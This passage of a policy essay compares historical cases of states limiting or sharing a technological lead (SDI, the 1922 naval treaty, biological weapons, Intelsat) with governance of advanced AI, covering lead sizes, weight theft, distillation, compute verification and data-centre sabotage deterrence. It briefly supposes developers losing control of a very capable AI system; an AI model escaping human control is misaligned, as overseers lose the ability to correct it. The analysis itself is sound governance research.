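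Reagan seems to have been sincere, since he made the same proposal privately to his own officials, who objected. According to the minutes of a White House meeting in September 1987, he asked why the two countries could not agree to exchange all their research results before either deployed. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, did not believe the United States could ever do that. General Robert Herres warned that much of the technology could be converted to offensive use. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the arms control agency, said it would be the largest technology transfer the West had ever made and would help the Soviet Union find ways to defeat the system. Gorbachev had therefore guessed correctly how Washington would react, even if he was wrong about Reagan.

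Reagan's offer to share SDI was never tested, because the United States never deployed a system. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and he and Reagan signed one that December. The Clinton administration ended SDI in 1993.

### Lead, verification and trust

| Decision | Expected American lead | Could the other side check? | Did the rival trust the offer? |
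|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–1952 | Disputed, from none to ten years | Yes, for large tests | The United States made no offer |
| MIRVs, 1970 | A few years | Yes for tests, but not after deployment | No |
| Limits on missile defences, 1972 | Little or none | Yes, by satellite | Enough to sign |
| Sharing missile defences, 1986 | Many years, but with no working system | Not a promise to share later | No |

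In 1945 the officials who expected a short monopoly were usually the ones who wanted an agreement, but in 1949 this pattern was nearly reversed. The General Advisory Committee's majority thought it far from certain that the Soviet Union would have a hydrogen bomb within ten years, and favoured restraint. Strauss and the Joint Chiefs feared a close race and wanted to build. Stimson had been comparing the monopoly with an agreement, while most people in 1949 were comparing a race with stopping alone. A leader who expects a rival to catch up soon has more reason to seek an agreement, but also more reason to keep building without one.

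A test ban is also fairer before anyone has tested. In 1949, a ban on hydrogen bomb tests would have left both the United States and the Soviet Union with theories but no weapon. By 1970, the United States had already tested MIRVs, so a ban on testing them would have kept the Soviet Union permanently behind. The easiest time to reach an agreement had been before those tests.

The same governments negotiated the missile defence treaty and the MIRV ban in the same talks, so trust does not explain why the treaty succeeded and the ban failed. Each side could check the other's compliance with the treaty for itself, and the treaty treated both equally. Reagan's offer needed far more trust than either, because Gorbachev would have had to accept American development of the defences years before he knew whether a later president would share them.

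## When has a leading state accepted limits or shared ownership?

The 1972 treaty between the superpowers limited missile defences, which neither had many of. In three other cases a leading state gave up more, at least on paper. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to scrap dozens of battleships, including many that the United States was still building. From 1964 the United States shared ownership of a global satellite network with its allies, and in 1969 it renounced biological weapons. Each time, the leader had reason to think its advantage would be expensive to keep or of little use on its own.

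### Scrapping battleships

After the First World War Britain still had the largest navy, but the United States was building faster. A 1916 American programme called for 16 new capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers, the biggest warships of the time), one of which was finished by 1921. According to the US Navy, President Woodrow Wilson's 1919 proposal would have added more than 50 first-line vessels and taken the American fleet past the British one. Voters turned against Wilson's agenda in 1920, and the new president, Warren Harding, saw political advantage in arms limitation.

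Harding's secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington with Britain, Japan, France and Italy on 12 November 1921. He first proposed cuts to his own country's navy (Harding and Hughes, 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*). The United States would scrap all 15 capital ships it had under construction, some of them more than 80% complete, on which it had already spent over $330 million. It would also scrap 15 older battleships. Hughes then named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped. The Spectator (1921) reported that the plan would scrap 66 ships in all, leaving Britain with 22, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10, and that none of the three would build a new one for ten years.

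Hughes argued that rules about how to compete would not work, because each country's building programme led to another's. He also said that no country should have to make the sacrifice alone.

The lead that Hughes offered to give up consisted mostly of ships that were still being built or only planned. By his figures, if all three countries had finished the ships on his list, the American fleet of modern capital ships would have reached about 1.1 million tons, around one and a half times the British total and twice the Japanese. The treaty instead gave the United States equality with Britain and a five-to-three advantage over Japan. But Congress would probably never have paid to finish and run the American ships. Japan had also planned eight more capital ships that it had not started. Building them would have made its fleet well over three-fifths the size of the American one.

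Britain arguably gave up more. It had been the strongest naval power for over a century and now accepted equality with the Americans, largely because it was deep in debt and could not have outbuilt them.

### Why Japan accepted a smaller fleet

Japan agreed to a permanently smaller fleet, but it had good reason to expect a race would leave it worse off. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* explains that the conference offered Japan security at sea without the expense of a new generation of capital ships. Japanese delegates spoke of escaping a defence burden "that stifles our industry".

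In return for accepting the ratio, Japan also got limits on American and British bases in the Pacific. In the treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), the United States, Britain and Japan promised not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii. An American fleet sent to fight Japan would therefore have been thousands of miles from a good repair base, while the smaller Japanese fleet would have been close to home.

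Reading Japan's diplomatic cables gave the Americans another advantage in the bargaining. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a US Department of Defense article, describes how Yardley's small codebreaking office in New York decoded a message from Tokyo on 2 December 1921. Japan had been insisting on 70% of the American tonnage, but the message authorised its delegates to accept 60% if pressed. Hughes kept pressing, and Japan agreed about a week later. The article warns that its account of Yardley's life may be only 80% true, partly because the records are incomplete.

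If the story is right, the codebreakers saved Hughes from conceding about 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. But they did not make the treaty possible, because Tokyo already preferred a deal. Tokyo said in the same message that it wanted to avoid a clash with Britain and America over armaments.

### Competition moves to cruisers and carriers

The treaty, signed on 6 February 1922, was looser than Hughes's plan in several ways. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted it to scrap. To balance this, the United States finished two of its 15 ships and Britain built two new ones. The larger changes were to other types of ship:

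| Total tonnage allowed (United States / Britain / Japan) | Hughes's plan, November 1921 | Treaty, February 1922 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 500,000 / 500,000 / 300,000 | 525,000 / 525,000 / 315,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 80,000 / 80,000 / 48,000 | 135,000 / 135,000 / 81,000 |
| Cruisers and destroyers | 450,000 / 450,000 / 270,000 | No total, but no ship over 10,000 tons or with guns over 8 inches |
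| Submarines | 90,000 / 90,000 / 54,000 | No total |

France and Italy could each have 175,000 tons of capital ships and 60,000 tons of carriers. France refused a low limit on submarines, so Britain refused to limit the smaller ships it used to hunt them.

The treaty had no inspectors. Each government had to tell the others when it laid down and finished each new capital ship or carrier, and how big the ship was. The others could check most of this through spies and newspapers. A government that wanted to leave had to give two years' notice, so the others would have time to start building too.

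The main navies soon began building cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on total numbers, and Hall (1982) says this failure led to the low point of Anglo-American relations in the period. The United States, Britain and Japan did agree on limits in London in 1930. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* notes that the limits extended to destroyers and submarines, with the United States and Britain each allowed up to 150,000 tons of destroyers. France and Italy did not accept the new limits.

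Aircraft carriers were the more important gap. The treaty restricted battleships, which admirals valued most in 1921, but left plenty of room for the carriers that later replaced them. The delegates raised Hughes's proposed carrier limit by more than two-thirds and allowed each country to convert two of the large hulls it would otherwise have scrapped. Hughes had listed the unfinished *Akagi* and *Kaga* for scrapping, but Japan turned them into carriers, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

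According to EBSCO, Japan renounced the treaty on 29 December 1934, three years after it had occupied Manchuria. The limits expired two years later. They had held for about 14 years between three countries that did not fully trust one another, and saved all of them a great deal of money. Many Japanese naval officers had resented the ratio from the start, and once they had more power in Tokyo, the treaty could only delay Japan's exit by two years.

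### Renouncing biological weapons

The United States had run a biological weapons programme since the Second World War. By 1969 Congress and the public were increasingly critical of it, partly because of the Vietnam War. That April Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, asked for a review. The US State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a list of the government's papers, records that Laird wanted officials to stop using the term "CBW" because it lumped together the separate chemical and biological programmes.

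The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's review, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), went to the National Security Council on 10 November. It described a programme that could not have done much in a war. The armed forces had eight aircraft spray devices, no missiles to deliver biological agents and no large stock of dry agent. The programme cost $36.4 million a year.

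The paper gave several reasons to doubt that the weapons were worth keeping:

- They take time to make people ill, so they are of little use when an army needs quick results.
- Their effects are hard to confine to a target, and some diseases could spread beyond the people first infected.
- The United States did not appear to need them to deter a biological attack.
- Keeping them would limit what it could support in arms control talks.

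The paper also warned that the weapons were cheap. A country with even a limited modern industry could make crude ones from published science in converted pharmaceutical plants. No country was known to have worked out how to detect an attack in time or protect people against a large one. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it stood to gain little from a cheap weapon of mass destruction and could lose a lot if poorer countries acquired one. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger, had been sending him studies with similar arguments that the weapons were high-risk and of little use, as Wampler (2001) recounts in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*.

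In favor of a stockpile, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group noted that it might help deter others and would protect against a technical surprise at very little extra cost. Without a standby production plant, making militarily useful amounts would take two to three years.

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, destroy its stocks and do only defensive research. He said that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Kissinger ordered an annual review of the remaining research in *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*. In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce.

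Nixon promised only not to use chemical weapons first, although Wampler describes him as ending the offensive chemical programme as well as the biological one. The United States kept about 30,000 tons of mustard and nerve agents. Its officials believed that the Soviet Union had a large chemical stockpile and planned to put chemical warheads on about a third of its ground-launched tactical missiles and rockets in a nuclear war. They also thought that if the United States responded with chemical weapons, Soviet troops would have to fight in cumbersome protective clothing too. Nixon therefore gave up biological weapons, which his advisers considered nearly useless, and kept the chemical weapons they thought they might need, which suggests that military value counted for more than moral revulsion.

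Nixon also wanted the credit. According to Wampler, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff the next day that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved this.

### A convention without inspectors

In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty banning the production and possession of biological weapons. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group pointed out that the treaty did not provide for on-site inspections, and that the United States could not detect violations with its own intelligence. Accepting one treaty it could not verify would make it harder for the United States to refuse others. But if the United States was going to give up the weapons anyway, it would be no less secure with the treaty than without it, and even an unreliable promise from other countries might do some good.

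In 1946 the Americans insisted on verification before they would give up the atomic bomb. In 1969 they decided that they did not need biological weapons whether or not others had them, so verification mattered much less.

The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together. It dropped this demand in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons but allows work on vaccines and other protection. This distinction is hard to enforce because, as the 1969 paper acknowledged, defensive research needs some offensive research. For example, testing a vaccine or a detector requires the germ it is meant for.

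Even the American government did not fully comply with Nixon's order. In 1975 a Senate committee led by Frank Church revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had kept a small collection of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax.

The Soviet violation was far larger. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, much of it under Biopreparat, an organisation founded in 1973 that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

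Wampler suggests that revelations such as the CIA's secret stock probably helped motivate the Soviet programme by leading Soviet officials to suspect that the Americans had never stopped. The committee revealed the stock only in 1975, after the expansion had begun, so the news could have reinforced Soviet suspicions but could not have caused the original decision to cheat. Soviet officials could not inspect American laboratories, so they had no way to confirm that Nixon's renunciation was real, although it mostly was.

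Governments later tried to add monitoring to the Biological Weapons Convention, but in July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected the proposed rules. It doubted that inspectors could verify compliance and worried that inspections would expose defensive research and companies' confidential information. The case illustrates the trade-off between transparency and security in a technology where almost all the equipment also has civilian uses.

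### Sharing a satellite network

The United States shared ownership of communications satellites with other countries. It had launched its first in 1958. The Soviet Union did not launch one until 1965, and France and Germany did not until 1974.

In 1962 the US Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat, an international organisation that would own the system. The fullest account of the arrangement here is Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which favours Intelsat as a template for AI and so may stress its successes.

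The United States did this without pressure from foreign governments. President John F. Kennedy wanted a quick success after the Soviet Union put the first man in space in April 1961, and a network that served developing countries would be good propaganda. His administration also expected that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build its own system and serve mainly rich countries. The United States also needed other countries to agree on radio frequencies and to build or permit ground stations. A satellite link to a country without a ground station is worthless, so the network became more valuable as more countries joined, unlike the atomic bomb, which lost value to its first holder each time another country acquired it.

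Votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the system, which favoured the United States because it made the most international calls. The members agreed in 1964 that the first rules would be temporary, and permanent ones took effect in 1973:

| | Temporary rules, 1964 | Permanent rules, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | About 60%, and never below 50.5% | At most 40% |
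| Manager of the system | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
| Separate satellite systems | Not allowed | Allowed through a set procedure |

Under the temporary rules, the Americans could block any decision but could not pass the most important ones alone. For those they needed another 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. After 60 days without agreement, the requirement fell to 8.5% for some decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that share, so Europe could delay these decisions but not stop them.

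Besides votes, the allies received satellite service, a return on the money they invested and free access to the inventions and technical data. Their companies could win contracts in proportion to their country's investment, if their price and quality were competitive. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they negotiated for the best terms they could get.

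Both sides expected the American lead to shrink. The Americans wanted control during the first years, when members would choose the type of satellite, and would accept less later. They got the high-orbit satellites they preferred, which stay above one point on the equator and need simpler ground stations. In return they promised to renegotiate, and they did so even though it meant losing their majority. This is a rare case of a leading state agreeing in advance to give up power and then doing so. The promise was easier to keep than a promise to disarm, because the Americans were risking revenue and influence rather than their security, and they still needed partners for the network to work.

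The United States did not share the technologies that mattered most to its armed forces. Intelsat did not give its members American rockets, which could carry nuclear warheads as well as satellites. Europe had no rocket of its own that could launch these satellites until 1979. A 1965 presidential directive also prohibited launching communications satellites from the United States outside Intelsat, so for years an ally that disliked the terms had no practical way to leave and compete. The Pentagon ran separate military satellites, and American arms export rules restricted what Intelsat could learn from them.

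Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It later lost business to regional satellites and undersea cables, and its members privatised it in 2001. The Soviet Union stayed outside and set up a much smaller network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that a leader will share a commercial network with partners, but little evidence about whether it would share a weapon with a main rival.

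### Airliners that could become bombers

A civilian technology is harder to share when it can quickly become a weapon. Hughes left naval aircraft out of his 1921 plan because navies could easily adapt commercial types. At the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932, France proposed that governments hand their heavy bombers to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, and put civil aviation under international control. Without that control, a country that had given up its bombers might convert its airliners and attack neighbours that had disarmed. The plan resembled the later one for atomic energy. France had one of Europe's strongest air forces and Germany one of its largest airlines, so each country suspected the other of protecting its own advantage. Britain opposed international control of airlines and wanted to keep using bombers to police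 its empire. The delegates never agreed, and Germany left the conference in October 1933.

### The cases compared

The table below sets these cases beside the atomic bomb and the later American weapons. It includes only cases where someone seriously proposed limits or sharing, and leaves out the many technologies whose leaders never considered either. The sample therefore can't be used to calculate a success rate, and it probably makes leaders look more generous than they usually are. The cases are also not independent, because six of the nine involve the United States and the Soviet Union, and Nixon and Kissinger handled three of those six within four years. The entries for the value of keeping a lead reflect what officials thought at the time, which was sometimes wrong.

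| Case | Size of lead | Value of keeping it | Ease of checking | Who received a share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1921–22 | Britain ahead in ships afloat, the United States in ships being built | Moderate, at very high cost | Easy | Nobody, but Britain got equality and Japan three-fifths | Limits held until 1936, while competition moved to other ships |
| Aviation, 1932–33 | France strong in bombers, Germany in airliners | High | Hard, because airliners could become bombers | Nobody | No agreement |
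| Atomic bomb, 1945–49 | Sole holder for four years | High, to offset the Soviet army | Hard without access to mines and plants | Britain, until 1946 | No agreement, and a Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–52 | Disputed, from none to ten years | High to the military, low to some scientists | Easy for large tests | Nobody | No offer, and both sides built it |
| Communications satellites, 1964–73 | Years ahead of everyone | Low without foreign partners | Little need, as members owned the system jointly | Allies at first, then many other countries | Global network by 1969 |
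| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | Unclear, as little was known of the Soviet programme | Low | Very hard | Nobody | A convention without inspectors, which the Soviet Union broke |
| Missiles with several warheads, 1970 | A few years | High | Easy for tests, hard after deployment | Nobody | No ban, and both sides deployed them |
| Limits on missile defences, 1972 | Little or none | Low, as attackers could overwhelm them | Easy by satellite | Nobody, but the limits were equal | Treaty signed |
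| Sharing missile defences, 1986 | Many years, but no working system | High to Reagan | Impossible for a promise to share later | Nobody | Gorbachev did not believe the offer, and the United States never deployed the system |

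## How does advanced AI differ from atomic energy as something to control?

In 1945 the United States government owned the only plants that could make an atomic bomb, and a rival needed years of industrial effort to copy them. In December 2026 several private companies can build the most advanced AI systems, their closest Chinese rivals are months behind, and a finished system is a set of computer files that can be copied. Public figures nonetheless compare the two technologies. Klyman and Piliero recount in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) that António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and that Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, suggested a counterpart to the agency that regulates American nuclear plants.

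### What scholars take from the comparison

The 43 works that Hatz reviews apply nuclear history to four problems: how governments first respond to a powerful technology, how rivals compete over it, which treaties or international bodies might manage it, and how to regulate safety at home. Critics of the comparison object that a bomb is one kind of weapon, while AI has uses across the economy. They add that software is harder to detect than uranium, that companies do most of the development, and that the technology changes too fast for institutions to keep up.

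Hatz replies that nuclear history can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it offers well-developed ideas, such as those about deterrence, and a record of policies that failed. Even finding that inspectors could not monitor software as the IAEA monitors nuclear material would teach scholars something. This is a fair reason to study the history, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to copy a nuclear institution.

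The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, writing for the Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen, a German research centre, thinks critics often oversimplify nuclear technology by saying that it had a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and that AI has none. She answers that most proliferation crises were disputes over where the line was, and that governments settled on it by negotiation. The trouble over denaturing supports her view, since the line that Barnard and colleagues drew in 1946 soon looked wrong.

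The best-known warning comes from Boudreaux and co-authors at RAND, an American research institute, who conclude from the Baruch Plan that a deal which locks in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals. According to Hatz, their *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025) contrasts the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which they think became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They consider a similar bargain on AI unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

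The warning is sound, but history supports it less clearly. Stalin would probably have wanted his own bomb whatever terms he was offered. The Non-Proliferation Treaty locked in the lead of five countries, and most others joined anyway, but few of them were close to having a bomb, so they gave up little. A country that expects to catch up soon would give up much more by joining such a treaty, and China is in that position in AI today.

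### Several companies share the lead

Companies built more than 90% of the notable frontier models (the most capable AI systems of their time) in 2025, according to Fudan University's commentary on the 2026 AI Index, an annual survey. American companies lead as a group, but no single company is far ahead and nobody has a technological monopoly. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50. Six models came first in at least one of its nine tests, including Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot.

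Competition makes each AI company less willing to hold back alone, because its customers can move to a rival. A rule that bound all of them would hurt each one less. But a government would find AI harder to hand over than the bomb. Truman could have offered Oak Ridge to an international body because the United States owned it. A president who wanted to do the same with AI would first have to make several companies give up control of their main product. These companies already sell the use of their models to almost anyone who pays, so the benefits of AI spread without a treaty, but decisions about what to build next are much harder to share.

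### How far ahead the leaders are

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Some developers publish them so that anyone can download and run the model, while others keep them private and sell access. Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight and most of the best American ones are closed, so researchers often use the gap between open and closed models as a rough guide to the gap between Chinese and American ones, or vice versa.

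Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. The research group Epoch AI uses its own index to compare American and Chinese models in a similar way. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 tests, eight of which use questions that developers cannot see in advance. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looks only at skills useful for attacking or defending computer systems.

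| Source | Period | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| Barry | Autumn 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | 6–7 months |
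| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 93 days |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, and closed models | 177 days |

The measured gap between the best open-weight model and the leader depends heavily on the test. It is wider on private questions, perhaps because developers can train on public ones, deliberately or not. In October Artificial Analysis changed its index so that 60% of it relied on private questions or answers, and the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. Much of that jump came from the new tests, though the actual gap between the models may also have grown.

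According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence reported in the same month that Chinese models were only 3% behind American ones, the smallest gap on record. They compared scores on a single set of tests, where V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 81.1 and the best American model scored 83.4. On Artificial Analysis's new index, a version of V4.1 Flash scored 32 against 58.

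Governments may care most about dangerous skills, and the lead in these has been larger. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that British and American government testers scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 32.2% on cyberattack ability in July, when the top American models averaged 76.2%. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached their scores earlier with private models. In 1945 Washington could only guess how far behind its rival was. Today anyone can test the follower's published models, but outsiders don't know how good the leader's best model is.

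Observers disagree about how the gap will change. Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, calls it "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the gap could grow to nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American companies have made their models harder to copy.

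A lag of a few months is much shorter than the four years the Soviet Union needed to match the American atomic bomb, but a lead that small can last for years. Epoch AI found that every frontier model from 2023 to 2025 was American, although Chinese models were never far behind. A leader could therefore expect to stay seven months ahead for many years, which would give it more reason to keep its advantage, rather than share it, than the short lag suggests.

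The size of its lead also limits how much the United States could slow down alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them, so he wants to keep the lead as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks fear of China drives the debate more than measurements do, so the United States may never feel far enough ahead. Baruch's demand for "adequate" controls also left unclear how much would be enough. A country that widens its lead before negotiating also makes its offer look more like the locked-in advantage RAND warned about.

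### How AI capability spreads

Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union information about the bomb, but Soviet engineers still had to produce the plutonium. A spy who stole a model's weights would have the finished product and could avoid controls on the hardware needed to train it. The weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot published, take up about 1.56 terabytes and fit on a portable hard drive. Sastry and colleagues point out, in one of the works Hatz reviews, that nuclear technology has no direct equivalent.

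The thief would still need hardware to run the model. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more specialised chips for running Kimi K3. Other software needs at least eight chips of a newer type. Most people who can download the largest models can't run them. A government or a large company could run a stolen model without repeating the training.

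Methods also spread as researchers publish papers and change jobs, and rivals can learn from a new product that something is possible, as Soviet scientists did from the American hydrogen bomb test. Toby Ord, in another of the works Hatz reviews, concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even wartime secrecy would not stop the key ideas in AI from leaking. He advises against putting off safety research until just before developers build powerful AI, because rivals would be too close behind to leave time for it.

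Rivals can also learn from a model's answers. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the replies. In September 2026 three American agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of distilling advanced American models on a large scale. Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress. Anthropic has strengthened its defences, and hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning gives a copier less to learn from. But a company that sells access to a model has to provide its answers, whereas the United States could use its bombs as a deterrent without giving anyone access to them.

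All this makes an AI lead harder to protect, which gives the leader a reason to bargain while the lead lasts. It also makes the leader less willing to hand over weights or methods, because it can't take them back. Even sharing safety techniques carries some risk. Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and found that the more complex techniques required close technical contact, which risked exposing each side's sensitive information.

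### What outsiders can check

Some parts of AI development are visible. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, so sales records can show where many of them went. Large data centres show up in satellite photographs and use a lot of electricity. An inspector who knew how many chips a building held and how much power it used could calculate an upper limit on the computing done there in a month.

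The inspector could not tell from this what the computing was for, because the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips and leave no physical trace.

A bomb needed a fairly fixed amount of fissile material, but the computing needed for a given level of AI can fall quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, an American model released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released four months later, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth as many, yet the two scored 147 and 145 on Epoch's index. If each chip performs 10 quadrillion operations a second in practice, under a third of the speed that Tom's Hardware gives for Nvidia's newest design, training Grok 4 in 90 days would take about 6,400 chips, and training Kimi K2 Thinking would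 take 54. It would be hard to hide 6,400 chips from someone counting them, but 54 would fit in one room. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and neither training figure includes failed experiments.

A change in how companies train models makes inspection harder still. Qian cites an estimate that pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, falls from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026. Post-training, which improves an existing model, rises from 5% to 55%. In much of post-training, the model attempts tasks and learns from the results, which looks a lot like serving customers to an outside observer. A treaty limiting only large pre-training runs would miss most training.

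Ownership records may also fail to show who is using a chip, because Chinese companies have rented advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Electricity generation is a poor guide to a whole country's progress in AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that a shortage of advanced chips holds it back. Companies also disclose less than they used to, with their average score on an openness index falling from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University.

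Researchers who study verification mostly recommend starting with hardware. Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that checking an AI treaty might be no harder than some nuclear verification that had worked, if governments concentrated on chips and did the remaining work on verification methods in advance. Alan Hickey takes the treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a model and wants developers to make permitted systems easier to distinguish from restricted ones. Others doubt that anyone can verify limits on software as reliably as limits on missiles, and would rely more on shared norms and voluntary openness.

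The tools available now mostly control hardware. Governments can restrict chip sales, and the United States has recently tightened its rules on renting them. Governments could also ask each other to declare large data centres and let inspectors count the chips. Researchers are still working out how to check what a particular training run is for without seeing the company's secrets. The trade-off between transparency and security is severe for AI because a data centre may hold military and commercial work side by side.

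On balance, weak verification makes a leader less willing to share, because the leader cannot be sure that a follower has stopped. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks that nuclear-style governance could suit AI that is very dangerous, needs substantial resources and depends on physical assets that others can monitor. The largest training projects meet the last two conditions today, so weak verification is less of an obstacle for them. A year later, an equally capable model might not meet those conditions, because developers can build it with far fewer chips.

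### Whether a bigger lead keeps its value

Once two countries can each destroy the other even after being attacked, additional warheads are worth much less, so both countries lose little by agreeing to limit them. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the largest strategic gain from nuclear weapons comes with the first one, because even an old, simple bomb changes a country's position. The strategic value of AI rises gradually, without such a threshold.

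If AI advances gradually, the leader has no obvious point at which it can stop and feel safe, because each improvement may bring more economic or military power. This makes the leader less willing to accept limits. But gradual gains also make smaller bargains possible, since giving up one month of a seven-month lead is a much smaller step than giving up the last few atomic bombs.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the first country to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might dominate the rest. In their 2025 proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each major power would deter the others from building it by threatening to sabotage their data centres. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, calls the analogy with nuclear deterrence provocative. If the threat worked, it would provide some of the mutual vulnerability that RAND considers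 missing, and a leading country whose data centres were exposed would have more reason to negotiate. But each country would have to notice a rival's project in time, and bombing a data centre would achieve little if the model's weights were already stored elsewhere.

### Whether people agree on the danger

Governments began negotiating over atomic energy after two bombs had destroyed two cities, so they agreed on what the weapon could do even though they disagreed about almost everything else. No AI system has caused a comparable disaster. Fudan University's commentary reports 233 documented AI safety incidents in 2024 and 362 in the latest count, but these figures don't show whether a catastrophe is likely.

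Experts disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI. In 2023 some of the field's leading scientists signed a statement that ranked this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Other researchers think such fears are exaggerated or distract from harm that AI already does. Several of the works Hatz reviews treat this disagreement as a serious obstacle to nuclear-style institutions. It does make a leader less willing to share, because the leader would certainly give something up under an agreement, while the disaster the agreement might prevent is disputed.

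In 1946, agreement about the danger of atomic weapons was not enough to bring them under shared control. Truman had to fear a Soviet bomb, but he did not have to fear that an American bomb would act on its own. Some AI researchers fear that developers could lose control of a very capable system, and a leader who believed this would have a reason to accept limits even while far ahead.

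## What would shared control of advanced AI look like?

Researchers have drafted several plans for sharing advanced AI, which differ mainly in what they would share. Governments could jointly own a single AI project, or people around the world could own shares in AI companies. Leading countries could offer the benefits of AI to other countries that follow safety rules. An international authority could run the most advanced work, as planners wanted for atomic energy in 1946. Or the United States and China could both stop training more capable systems and inspect each other.

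Most of these plans concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work, or the superintelligence that might follow it. Useful questions for comparing them are what the leader gives up and when, what its rivals get, who checks compliance, what happens after a breach, and what position each party is in if the plan collapses.

### A project that governments own together

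Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the rules of Intelsat, the satellite organisation in which the United States began with most of the votes. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which the chip industry depends on. Taiwan is also essential to the industry, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join.

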